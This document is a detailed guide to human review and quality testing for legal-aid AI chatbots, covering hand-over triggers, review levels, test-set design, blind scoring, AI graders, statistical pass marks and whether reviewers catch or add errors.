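Reviewing every output before it is used makes sense when each one carries high stakes, the volume is low and a qualified person is already involved. *MERCI Cards* (2026) describes Redo.io, a nonprofit platform that helps public defenders in California show racial disparity in sentencing. Conventional software calculates the statistics, a language model drafts an explanation of what those statistics do and don't support, and an attorney must review every report before filing it.

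People can disagree about which tasks require a human check. The NCSC TRI Consortium's *Principles and Practices for AI in State Courts* (2025) listed drafting a judicial opinion as a moderate-risk use in February. By August, the consortium had moved it to high risk. A service should record its reasons for classifying each task so that it can revisit them.

Sampling review with hand-over suits high-volume work in which most errors are minor or recoverable. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) requires a responsible person to approve AI outputs before release, but accepts sampling for repetitive batches such as AI-assisted text scanning. Sampling helps the service measure how well the system works, but does little for the individual user. If 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong and staff reread a random 5%, they will find about one of the 20. The service relies on hand-over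 triggers to protect people whose cases can't wait.

At the lightest level, the system only chooses which approved text to show, and no one reviews each output. A person checks each text once, and again whenever the law changes. Court chatbots in Arizona, Los Angeles and Miami answer frequent questions and help people find their way around the court's website, according to the State Justice Institute's *NCSC Offers Guidance About Using Court Chatbots to Expand Access to Justice*. Approved text suits frequent questions like these. The remaining risk is that the system shows a correct text to the wrong person, such as the 20-day rule to a tenant facing eviction. If a language model is allowed to reword the text freely, nobody has approved what the user reads, and the output belongs at a stricter level.

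### When the system should hand over to a person

A service should fix its triggers before launch. A reasonable minimum for housing would be:

- A deadline falls within days, or the user has court papers and doesn't know the deadline.
- A hearing is pending. What the user files or agrees to now may bind her, and a duty lawyer may be able to attend.
- The user mentions domestic violence. Ordinary advice can be dangerous here, for example if it leads to a letter arriving at an address she shares with the abuser.
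- Someone is in detention. They may not get a second chance to ask, and experts in Cheong and colleagues' workshops considered a lawyer essential in criminal matters.
- Sources conflict, as when the court's website gives five days and an old leaflet gives 20. A model may choose one without mentioning the other.
- The question is outside the system's coverage, such as one about a commercial lease or a home in another state.

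One expert also wanted guardrails for messages that mention self-harm. Those users need a crisis service before they need a lawyer.

Users rarely say that they meet a trigger. The tenant in the opening example asked only how long she had. Two fixed questions, whether she had received court papers and what date was on them, would have identified her as urgent. Longer questionnaires carry a risk because conversations with a chatbot generally lack the confidentiality of a talk with a lawyer, and an opponent may be able to obtain them in court. The service should therefore ask only for the information it needs to check the triggers.

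A hand-over also has to reach someone in time. If the lawyers have gone home, the chatbot should still show the approved text on deadlines and the phone number of a service that is open.

### Eight housing questions

Suppose a charity runs a chatbot for tenants in one county and has two duty lawyers who can usually reply the same day. It might sort eight common questions as follows.

| Question | Level | Reason |
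| --- | --- | --- |
| Where is the court? | Approved content | A wrong address could make someone miss a hearing, but staff can check a short list once and the court papers usually repeat it |
| What is a default judgment? | Approved content | The meaning is settled and the same for every user |
| How long do I have to answer an eviction claim? | Approved content, with immediate hand-over | An error could cost the home, but so could waiting for a reviewer |
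| How do I get my landlord to fix the heating? | Sampling review | The usual first steps are safe and reversible; a child or ill person without heat triggers a hand-over |
| Can you draft a letter asking for my deposit back? | Sampling review | The tenant can check the facts, and a second letter can correct most mistakes |
| Can I stop paying rent until the repairs are done? | Prior review | Withholding rent wrongly can lead to eviction, and the conditions vary by place |
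| Can you draft my answer to the eviction claim? | Prior review, same day | A missing defence may be hard to add later, and the tenant won't know that it is missing |
| Should I sign this settlement? | A person does the task | Signing may give up the home for good, and the right choice depends on her evidence, her options and what the landlord would accept |

High stakes don't always call for a reviewer on each reply. For the deadline question, the chatbot can immediately state the county's rule in words a lawyer has approved, while a duty lawyer works out the actual date from the tenant's papers. For the settlement, the chatbot can collect the document and book an urgent call, but the lawyer has to make the recommendation. In many places only a lawyer may give it.

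Whether a person must check an output can depend on the recipient's circumstances. A deposit letter is routine until the tenant mentions that she left because her partner, who is also on the lease, was violent.

### The dispute over reviewing everything

Some people hold that any unreviewed output is unsafe. They point out that sorting can go wrong, and that a question that looks easy may come from someone like the driver with DACA status. A reviewer who reads every conversation has at least a chance of noticing such a case. Universal review also makes responsibility clear. Oregon asks its reviewers to be able to say "If this is wrong, it's on me" before release.

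Opponents answer that reviewers have limited time. Suppose the two duty lawyers can spend a combined ten hours a day on review and 300 questions arrive, which leaves two minutes for each. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) estimates that a legal expert needs three to four minutes to review each question in a standard legal test set. At that pace, the lawyers would finish about 170 and leave 130 people waiting. If approved text can safely be used for 200 of the questions, the lawyers can spend six minutes on each of the other 100.

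The people left waiting often have no other source of help. The Utah Courts (2020) order that created the state's experiment with new kinds of legal provider cites a study that found low-income Americans got too little legal help, or none, with 86% of their civil legal problems in 2016–17. *MERCI Cards* notes that, for public defenders, the effort one filing takes often determines whether anyone brings the claim.

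There is less evidence that lighter review of easy cases improves the review of hard ones. *LeMAJ* estimates that letting an AI grader pick the answers that need human attention would cut the time needed to review its test set from just under eight hours to about five. This doesn't show that reviewers would catch more errors in the cases they still review.

Having people review everything is also a less certain standard than it sounds. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026) tested an AI tool on litigation documents and found that it identified 89% of the documents human reviewers had marked relevant, and that the reviewers agreed with 85% of its selections. These figures measure agreement with the reviewers, who may have been wrong in some of the disputed cases.

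Garfield is an English firm that uses AI to pursue small unpaid debts. When the SRA, the solicitors' regulator, authorised it in 2025, the firm's founder was checking every document. He planned to move later to a "risk-based sampling approach", according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. The SRA's conditions for the firm are useful however much of the output a person reviews. The system cannot propose case law, clients approve each step, and named solicitors answer for every output.

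Accounts conflict on how much human review Garfield's outputs received. In the American Arbitration Association's podcast *Garfield Law*, a host says the founder reviews all outputs, while Owens (2026), in *A British AI law firm just won a court case*, writes that Garfield prepared the documents for a £7,000 trial without any human lawyer's involvement. The firm says clients have started more than 600 claims, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*, but that figure does not show how many documents contained errors.

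Universal review, in which a person checks every output, is the better choice at launch, when nobody yet knows where the system fails, and for outputs that go straight into a court file. It is hard to defend as a permanent rule for a busy public service because it delays urgent replies and takes up lawyers' time with simple questions, such as the court's address. But its supporters are right that sorting questions by how much review they need sometimes fails, so a service should check a sample even from the class that gets the least review, to find questions put there by mistake.

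### Evidence for moving to a lighter level

Utah's scheme is a working model for relaxing oversight. The state sets requirements according to how closely a lawyer supervises the service (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025, *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox*). Software with little or no lawyer involvement falls in the top tier. Its provider must report monthly, and two lawyers independently audit 20 of its case files. The provider can switch to reporting every six months only after 12 months of satisfactory progress, 150 completed services, a compliance review and a satisfactory audit. The tiers with more lawyer involvement require 100 or 50 completed services.

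A service that borrows this idea should draw the files at random, which would be safer than letting the provider gather them, as in Utah. It should also check more than 20 files for serious errors, because even if all 20 are clean, the true rate of serious errors could still be above 10%.

The case for a lighter level of review for a single class of questions, such as deposit letters, should rest on records of each correction and its severity from a period of prior review. A low number of corrections proves little by itself, because reviewers who trust the AI too much (automation bias) also make few corrections. A second lawyer should therefore recheck a random share of the outputs without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. Staff should also submit invented cases that ought to trigger a hand-over and count how many don't. An adviser who asks to approve low-risk answers herself needs the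 same evidence, because that is also a lighter level of review.

A class of outputs whose review has been relaxed should return to the stricter level of review when the law or the model changes, until new tests support relaxing it again. Canadian government departments must similarly update their assessments when a system's function or scope changes.

The AI system's stated confidence can't replace this evidence. A chatbot's 95% confidence figure is just another output, and the outdated rule behind a wrong answer can also produce a high confidence figure. The figure is useful only if someone has checked it against known answers. If 200 eviction answers were labeled 95% and 30 were wrong, the label should have been 85%. Each class of questions needs a separate check.

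Research on AI graders gives some reason to doubt a system's confidence in its own answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o, now an old model, graded AI-written answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam. It consistently gave them higher scores than the official examiners did and largely missed the weaknesses in law and logic that the examiners found. This is only indirect evidence, because GPT-4o was grading other models' answers.

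*Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from a simulated system that sends documents to an attorney when its uncertainty passes a set threshold. The system cut the risk of giving up legal privilege over confidential documents by up to 61% compared with a system working alone, and sent fewer than a quarter of the documents to attorneys. The documents were synthetic and the thresholds were calibrated, so a service can't assume the same gain from an untested score. Until it has run its own tests, a service can use low confidence as a reason to send a question to a person, but it should never use high confidence as a reason to cancel a hand-over.

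## Setting a quality threshold and testing against it

Whether a charity can launch its tenant chatbot, or later stop reading every draft, depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm its errors do. The charity should set its quality threshold before anyone sees the test results, because people who have spent a year building a tool will find reasons to accept a lower threshold. The ICO expects organisations to document their sampling method and size, their target accuracy rate and the tolerance around it.

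### What published tests can tell a buyer

The charity would save weeks of work if it could rely on someone else's figures. One figure that people still cite comes from a Stanford study of commercial legal research tools that look up sources before they answer. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, meaning that they stated something false or cited sources that did not support their claims. The products have changed since the study, so its results are now mostly of historical interest.

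*VLAIR* (2025), by the AI benchmarking company Vals AI, tested three legal products and ChatGPT on 200 American legal research questions in July 2025. The legal products scored 78–81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. Lawyers working without generative AI scored 71%, according to a Business Wire release from Alexi, one of the tested vendors. With about 200 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of plus or minus five or six points, so the test can't show whether any of the four products is more accurate than the others.

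Vendors also chose whether to take part. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, two of the largest legal publishers, did not opt in, and that vLex withdrew before publication because it thought the test did not suit its kind of tool. Since Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw before publication, the worst results may never appear.

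In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) examined eight systems that search a body of law and have a language model write an answer from the passages they find. Depending on the system and the body of law, between 8% and 48% of the answers contained at least one claim that the source did not support. The best combination, GPT-5 with a keyword search, had such claims in 8% of its answers on a civil code in French and 20% on the GDPR in English. When a legal expert wrote 142 new questions, half on each text, the same system's rate for the civil code rose from 8% to 34%.

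A buyer can use results like these to draw up a shortlist, but they can't replace a local test. They don't measure how a chatbot answers tenants in one county, the models tested are no longer current, and a new set of questions can change the result this much.

### Defining a correct answer

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* argues that a legal claim is reliable only if an authority supports it for the right jurisdiction, date, forum (the court or body that will decide) and stage of the case. The tenant's 20-day answer is based on a real rule but fails this test. A scorer who checked only that the rule existed would have passed the answer.

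The charity could count an answer as correct if every statement a tenant might act on is true in this county on the day of the test, and if it omits nothing that would change what she should do next. The second condition matters because every sentence in a reply can be accurate while the reply still leaves out a deadline.

The charity also has to decide whether to count unsupported claims or answers that contain them. In the tests by Das and colleagues, GPT-5 with the keyword search made an average of 18 separate claims per answer about the GDPR. The average share of unsupported claims was only 1.5%, yet 20% of the answers contained at least one. A vendor could truthfully advertise either figure, but the charity should count answers because a tenant receives a whole answer.

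The definition of an error matters just as much. With a different search method, 36% of GPT-5's answers on the GDPR contained a claim that the source contradicted or did not support, while only 5% contained one that the source contradicted. These figures are approximate at best, because some of the paper's rates for contradicted claims are higher than its rates for contradicted and unsupported claims combined. That should be impossible if the combined rates include all the contradicted claims. The charity should treat an unsupported statement as an error until someone confirms it, because a tenant cannot tell an unsupported deadline from a false one.

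### What to score besides accuracy

In *Measuring What Matters*, Margaret Hagan developed a scoring guide for answers to the public's legal questions. She had 46 members of the public try AI legal help tools, asked 21 legal professionals to rank possible criteria, and had legal experts rate real AI answers. She found that accuracy was necessary but not sufficient, and that clear steps people could take helped them most. An answer such as "Your landlord is violating tenant laws in your state" may be true, but it doesn't tell the tenant what to do.

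Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* sets out a guide that covers whether an answer fits the user's jurisdiction, gives specific steps, points to the right forms and services, asks for missing facts and uses plain language. The guide also covers warnings, bias and misstatements of law or procedure.

Some true answers are unsafe to give without a warning, such as that many American states let tenants withhold rent over repairs. Hagan wants such answers to state the risk and name an organisation to contact first. She also found that too many warnings can stop people from acting, particularly when they are told to consult a lawyer they can't afford. A guide should therefore give credit for a warning that names the risk and a source of help, and none for a general disclaimer.

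Both the public and the experts in her research gave legal citations low priority. Vals AI, which was testing tools for lawyers, gave cited authority 40% of the marks, accuracy 50% and presentation 10%. Each weighting suits its audience, so a charity that uses a marking guide designed for law firms will reward answers its tenants can't use.

A wrong or vague deadline should fail the whole answer, however helpful the rest is. I disagree here with Hagan, who suggests that a slightly less precise answer with clear steps can be worth more than an accurate one without them. Her example of a useful answer tells the tenant to respond within a short time, "often 7 days", while noting that the period may differ. A tenant who relies on that answer in a county with a five-day limit could lose her home. Hagan's own finding that the most harmful errors concern procedure, such as deadlines and court names,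 supports the stricter rule.

For the question "How long do I have to answer an eviction claim?", the charity's guide might look like this:

| Item | Pass | Fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline | Five days, counted from the right event | Any other number, or a range (serious error) |
| Jurisdiction | Names the county, or asks where the tenant lives | States a general rule as if it applied everywhere |
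| Next step | Names the form and explains where and how to file it | Tells her to respond promptly |
| Hand-over | Gives the duty lawyer's number and hours | Tells her to consult a lawyer, with no contact details |
| Warning | Says that the court may rule against her if she misses the date | No warning, or so many that the date is hard to find |
| Plain language | A tenant could repeat what she must do and by when | Uses "default" or "service" without explaining them |

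A scoring guide can be faulty. For *LexRubric* (2026), a set of 649 legal tasks with scoring guides, several experts independently drafted a guide for each task and then merged their drafts. The researchers also used the guides to score answers from three models of clearly different ability, and repaired any guide whose scores ranked the models in the wrong order or failed to separate good answers from bad. The charity can run a similar check cheaply by asking a housing lawyer to write a good, a mediocre and a dangerous answer to each of 20 questions, then scoring them with the guide. If the dangerous answers don't score lowest, the guide needs revising.

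### Building a test set from real questions

Tenants don't describe their problems the way examiners write questions. Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that legal benchmarks overstate how well AI will serve people without lawyers, because experts have already ordered the facts, removed the irrelevant ones and made the stage of the case clear. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from a legal exam benchmark and added either typing errors or irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery. The accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell, and the models' ranking changed.

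The experiment was small, the models are old, and a typing error in every second, third or fourth word is more than most people make. But the change in ranking matters to a buyer, because the model that does best on tidy questions may not do best on questions from a tenant. Das and colleagues also found that results depended on the type of question. On the civil code, a small open model with keyword search made unsupported claims in 26% of its answers to questions typical of legal experts and 80% of its answers to questions typical of citizens. With GPT-5 the figures were 12% and 3%.

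The charity should therefore take its questions from chat logs, emails and notes of phone calls, remove names and addresses, and leave the spelling and the irrelevant details alone. It should make sure that the set includes some kinds of question that a tidy exam would leave out:

- Questions with a false premise. A tenant who asks "Since I have 20 days, can I file after payday?" needs the system to correct her before it answers. On the expert-written GDPR questions in the study by Das and colleagues, GPT-5 with keyword search had unsupported claims in 31% of its answers to false-premise questions, against 16% for general research questions.
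- Questions with a missing fact, such as whether the home is subsidised. Lou and Shin cite research in which language models silently assumed the missing detail 41% of the time. The scorer should give credit for asking.
- Questions that ought to trigger a hand-over. The correct result is that the user reaches a person.
- Questions that don't name a place. Vals AI told the products which jurisdiction's law to search, and notes that its test may therefore not have measured their full ability to find sources. Tenants seldom include such an instruction.

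A random sample of last year's questions shows how the system performs on typical questions, but it may include only a few about eviction deadlines. The charity needs a second set containing only questions where an error would be serious. It should report the two results separately, because a combined score would depend on how many high-stakes questions the test happened to include.

Developers should not see the questions that decide whether the system passes, because they may correct its answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. Vals AI withheld its questions from every vendor. A charity that builds its own chatbot can split its questions in two, using one half to find and fix faults and keeping the other for the final test.

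### Scoring the answers blind

People who know that an answer came from the new chatbot may judge it more harshly or more kindly than it deserves. Vals AI removed details that would identify each product, mixed the products' answers with the lawyers' answers, and gave them to reviewers who were lawyers and law librarians. The reviewers had a reference answer for every question. At least two reviewers scored each response, and a third checked any score of zero.

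The charity can copy most of this with two housing lawyers who score separately. It shouldn't average their marks where a serious error is possible. If one lawyer gives three out of three and the other gives zero because she has noticed a wrong deadline, a dangerous answer ends up with a middling 1.5. A third person should settle such disagreements by looking up the rule.

High agreement between scorers is less reassuring than it looks. If each passes 90% of the answers, they would agree 82% of the time even if they did so at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

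kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the lawyers agree on 90% of the answers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa this low usually means the guide is vague. The lawyers should discuss the answers they disagreed on and rewrite the guide before they score the rest.

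### When an AI grader can stand in for experts

Expert scoring is slow. If two lawyers each scored 700 answers at three to four minutes an answer, they would need 70 to 93 hours between them, and they would have to start again after every major change. El Sayed reports the same problem in *Human vs. Automated Quality Assurance for Legal AI*, which covers Laitron, a legal chatbot he helped to test against 16 criteria. A full manual assessment of one field of law could take two weeks, while an AI grader produced a report in under 15 minutes. The grader usually found the major weaknesses, but it was more lenient than the human assessors and worse at spotting subtle legal errors. He gives no figures for this comparison, and he was assessing his own team's product, but researchers found similar leniency when GPT-4o graded answers to a Polish legal exam.

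Better measurements exist for the narrower task of checking citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, working in steps with search tools, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct, was only 55.0%. If both figures were calculated on the same basis, only about 41% of its alarms were correct. A checker like this can help a lawyer decide where to look first, but it misses too many errors and raises too many false alarms to be a good test of whether a system passes.

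Whether an AI grader can take over depends on which checks the guide requires. The Stanford Legal Design Lab suggests that a machine could check which types of content an answer includes, since this needs no judgment about accuracy. A grader could confirm that an answer names the county, links to the form and gives a phone number. It could also check answers nightly against a fixed fact, such as "five days". Experts should still decide whether the law is right, whether an error is serious and whether the system may launch.

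Before relying on a grader for anything more, the charity should compare the grader's marks with the experts'. Suppose the experts have found 30 wrong answers among 300 and the grader catches 24 of them. That is 80%, but with only 30 wrong answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. If a grader catches 80% of errors and raises no false alarms, it will score a system that is right 90% of the time at 92%. Such a grader always overstates the system's accuracy, so a service that uses one should raise its pass mark or have experts rescore a random sample of the answers the grader passed.

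### Setting the pass marks

Suppose the charity requires 90% of answers to be correct, a figure that also appears in a Nevada contract for an AI tool. The chatbot gets 90 of 100 test questions right. It has met the mark on this test, but another 100 questions might have gone differently. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with a result:

limits = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

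Here p is the share correct in the test, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 90 out of 100, the middle of the interval is (0.9 + 0.0192) / 1.0384 = 0.885 and the margin is 0.060, so the interval runs from about 83% to 94%. The chatbot may therefore be wrong on as many as one question in six. With 95 correct answers, the lower limit is still about 89%, just below the threshold.

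| Result | Share correct | 95% Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83–94% |
| 95 of 100 | 95% | 89–98% |
| 96 of 100 | 96% | 90–98% |
| 189 of 200 | 94.5% | 90–97% |
| 372 of 400 | 93% | 90–95% |

The charity can require either that the score reaches 90% or that the lower limit does. The first rule is too easy to pass by luck, because a chatbot with a true accuracy of 88% has about a one in three chance of getting at least 90 of 100 questions right. Under the second rule, that chatbot needs at least 96 right answers, so its chance of passing is less than 1%.

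But on a short test the second rule also rejects good systems. A chatbot whose true accuracy is 95% will score below 96 more than half the time. With 400 questions it needs 372 correct answers and will get them about 97% of the time. A charity without the resources to score 400 answers can still use the stricter rule, but it should expect to reject some tools that should have passed.

#### A separate limit for serious errors

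A single pass mark treats all errors alike. If one chatbot gives five wrong opening hours in 100 answers and another gives five wrong eviction deadlines, both score 95%. Weighted scoring guides can be worse, because under the weights Vals AI used, an answer could get nothing for accuracy and still earn 50% for its sources and presentation. The charity therefore needs a limit on serious errors that good performance elsewhere can't offset, and it has to define those errors before the test so that nobody can reclassify one as minor afterwards.

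The natural limit is zero serious errors in the test, but a clean test proves less than people tend to assume. If the true rate of serious errors is r, the chance of seeing none in n questions is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If none of the 300 answers contains a serious error, the upper limit on the serious error rate is about 1%. If the chatbot answers 10,000 questions of this kind a year, as many as 100 tenants could still get a seriously wrong answer. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 answers with no serious errors. A single serious error among the 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. The charity should then find and fix the cause of the error before testing again on new questions.

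These formulas assume that each question is a separate random draw from the questions the service will get. Three hundred rewordings of one question about heating repairs don't count as 300 tests. Asking 100 questions three times each doesn't either, but the repeats are worthwhile because a language model can answer the same question differently on different days. If any of the three answers contains a serious error, the charity should record the question as a failure.

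Testing alone therefore can't make a free-form chatbot safe enough to answer questions about eviction deadlines, at least on a charity's budget. This is another reason to answer those questions from approved text, and to use the 300 test questions to check whether the system shows each person the right text.

### Choosing what to compare the system with

A system can meet its quality threshold and still be no better than what it replaces. Whether it looks better may depend on the comparison, as Magesh and colleagues found when they tested Colorado's tool for drafting questions about unemployment claims. Eight of the state's adjudicators, the officials who decide claims, worked on 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. Two adjudicators handled each claim with the tool and two without it, and each adjudicator alternated weekly between using the tool and working without it.

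They produced 788 drafts. Six agency reviewers then made 1,598 comparisons between pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them. Some pairs included a draft by the model alone or the questions the agency had originally sent.

| Comparison | Number | Reviewers' preference | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone against the questions originally sent | 90 | Model 54%, original 31%, equal 14% | 0.1 |
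| Trial adjudicators without the tool against the questions originally sent | 105 | Adjudicators 56%, original 26% | 0.001 |
| Adjudicators with the tool against adjudicators without it | 750 | No clear preference | 0.37 |
| Adjudicators with the tool against the model alone | 202 | Strongly for the adjudicators | Below 0.001 |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the reviewers had no preference. A value of 0.1 makes the model's lead over the original questions suggestive, and the paper overstates this when it describes the model as significantly better than the historical record.

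All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, six said they would use it regularly, and half believed it saved time. The measured saving averaged four seconds per draft, which was not statistically significant. Time spent editing the model's questions on complex claims offset the time saved on easy ones. An agency relying on the staff survey and the historical comparison would probably have bought the tool, and would have missed that the same staff did just as well without it.

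Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for why the model could beat the original questions without helping the staff. The adjudicators in the trial may have been more expert than those who first handled the claims. They also worked without the pressure of a backlog, in an interface that gathered the facts in one place. Or they may have taken more care because they knew they were in a trial (the Hawthorne effect). The results fit all three explanations, since the adjudicators beat the original questions even without AI.

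The researchers conclude that the tool would probably improve quality in practice, especially when an agency is overloaded and has hired many new staff. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Their best evidence comes from only two adjudicators, who said the tool often helped them find new topics and whose unassisted drafts had been weaker than their colleagues'. Reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with the tool.

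The trial had other limits. Managers helped choose the participants, and the claims covered only people who had quit. Reviewers judged only the questions, so the trial does not show whether better questions would have led to more accurate or faster decisions. The design is still a good model for anyone buying a tool for staff. A fair test compares the same people with and without the tool, in the same period and on similar cases. It also tests staff and tool together, which matters because a tool's accuracy affects how well caseworkers perform.

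The charity should compare a public chatbot with the other help it could offer, as Porcaro argues. It can include answers from its leaflets, phone line and website in the same blind scoring, but it should check that the scoring guide treats them fairly. Vals AI thinks the lawyers in its test lost marks partly because they wrote shorter answers that omitted parts of the reference answer. A phone adviser who gives the right date in one sentence could lose marks in the same way. The chatbot should also stay within the limit on serious errors, even if it scores higher than the phone line.

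### Retesting after a change

A pass applies only to the version of the system tested and the law at the time. A newer model may do worse. *Commit or Abstain?* cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of false citations did not fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The charity should retest when the model, its instructions or its source documents change, and its contract should require the vendor to announce such changes in advance. When the law changes, someone has to correct the reference answers before the retest, or the test will mark answers based on the old rule as correct.

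A small test is more informative when the old and new versions answer the same questions. Suppose the old version got 93 of 100 right and the new one gets 91, having fixed six answers and broken eight. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven among 14 changed answers would occur about 79% of the time, so the lower score is little evidence that the new version is worse overall. A reviewer still needs to read each of the eight broken answers, because a single wrong eviction deadline is enough to stop the update.

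The charity also needs a plan in case a retest fails. The ICO suggests having a fallback ready in case reviewers find a problem that casts doubt on the system's competence, and moving to manual review if performance drops below the agreed level. The charity could keep the old version available, or send every draft on the affected topic to a duty lawyer until the new version passes.

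## Designing a review that catches errors

If an AI system falls short of a service's quality threshold, the service may launch it anyway and have a person review its outputs. This works only if the reviewer removes more errors than she adds. Reviewers do add errors; for example, a tired lawyer might change a correct five-day eviction deadline to 20 days because most civil claims allow 20.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

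The result depends on three rates. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer puts right) and f the false correction rate (the share of right outputs that she makes wrong). After review, the share of wrong outputs is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term covers the errors she misses and the second covers the errors she introduces. Review reduces errors when the total is smaller than e, which simplifies to:

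e > f / (c + f)

Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer corrects 70% of wrong outputs and changes 5% of right ones to wrong ones. The break-even point, above which her review reduces errors, is a system error rate of 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7%. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 outputs start with 100 errors. She misses 30 of them and introduces 45 among the 900 right outputs, which leaves 75. If the system is wrong 4% of the time, the outputs start with 40 errors. She misses 12 and introduces 48, which leaves 60.

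Improving the AI system can therefore make a useful review harmful, even if the reviewer works as before. She may also get worse, because vigilance tends to decline when failures are rare, as the EDPS points out.

The override rate doesn't show whether review is helping. In the second example, the reviewer changes 76 outputs, but 48 of those changes make a correct output wrong.

A plain count of errors also doesn't reflect how serious they are. Suppose 10 of the 40 errors are serious, and the charity scores each serious error as 20 points and each minor one as 1 point. The harm before review is 230 points. If the reviewer catches 70% of both kinds, the errors she misses are worth 69 points. The 48 correct outputs she spoils add 48 points if each new error is minor. The total falls to 117 points, about half, although the number of errors rises from 40 to 60.

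That result depends on her not introducing serious errors. If six of the 48 spoiled outputs contain a serious error, the total is 231 and the review has achieved nothing. The same happens if she fixes 27 of the 30 minor errors but only one of the 10 serious ones, even though her overall catch rate is still 70%. A service should therefore measure both rates separately for serious errors.

### What caseworkers did with a chatbot's suggestions

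*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on these rates for this kind of work. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food benefits and had about four years' experience on average. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules, each with four or five options. The researchers based the questions on common errors in official case reviews, and two experts confirmed each answer.

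A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The suggestions were real model outputs, but the researchers chose in advance which would be right and which wrong to simulate chatbots that were 53% to 100% accurate. They picked the most plausible wrong suggestions available.

In the table, the average accuracy of the suggestions is a calculation from the number of caseworkers at each level.

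| Chatbot | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31 | – | 49% |
| Low quality (53–73% accurate) | 26 | 63% | 57% |
| Medium quality (80–93%) | 17 | 87% | 73% |
| High quality (96–100%) | 51 | 98% | 76% |

The best chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, but the caseworkers' own judgment did not improve on the chatbots' suggestions. Caseworkers with the best chatbots scored 76%, and would have scored about 98% if they had accepted every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". It was worst on hard questions, where even caseworkers with a perfect chatbot got only 65% right.

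To measure the effect of a single wrong suggestion, the researchers looked at the 35 questions on which at least some caseworkers had seen one. The last column below applies the break-even formula to their results, with the caseworker as the chatbot's reviewer. It shows how high the chatbot's error rate must be before her review would improve on its suggestions.

| Questions | Accuracy with no suggestion | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Break-even error rate |
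| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 33% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 48% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 71% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% | 59% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer without help. For its suggestions to do more good than harm, a chatbot would have to be right about 81% of the time on easy questions, but only 17% of the time on hard ones. The 81% figure is rough because it is based on only four questions, but it suggests that a service should consider hiding the AI's suggestion on topics its staff already know well.

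The break-even rates are far higher than the 6.7% in the invented example. On these 35 questions, a caseworker would improve on the chatbot only if it was wrong more than half the time, and nobody should deploy a chatbot that inaccurate. The chatbot that inspired the study, built by Nava for caseworkers in Los Angeles, got 85% of the study's questions right.

### Why people accept wrong suggestions and reject right ones

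The caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and this rate did not differ significantly with the chatbot's quality. Someone who accepts 70% of suggestions regardless of quality will accept most of the wrong ones and reject many of the right ones. The same inability to judge suggestions can therefore cause both overreliance and underreliance.

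Gosciak and colleagues attribute the rejected suggestions to a lack of trust, although they did not test this. More trust would have raised scores in their experiment because most of the suggestions were right, but it would also have made the wrong ones more damaging. Years of experience made little difference to accuracy.

Medical research has found the same weakness in specialists. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong antidepressant recommendations led to worse treatment choices when they came with a simple, easily understood explanation.

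Better models may not make errors easier for reviewers to catch. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested seven language models on five sets of questions to see whether the models' reasons helped people judge their answers. Larger and better-trained models were more accurate, but their reasons were no more useful for spotting wrong answers. Adding relevant information from outside the model helped, but changing the style of the reasons or adding well-calibrated expressions of confidence did not.

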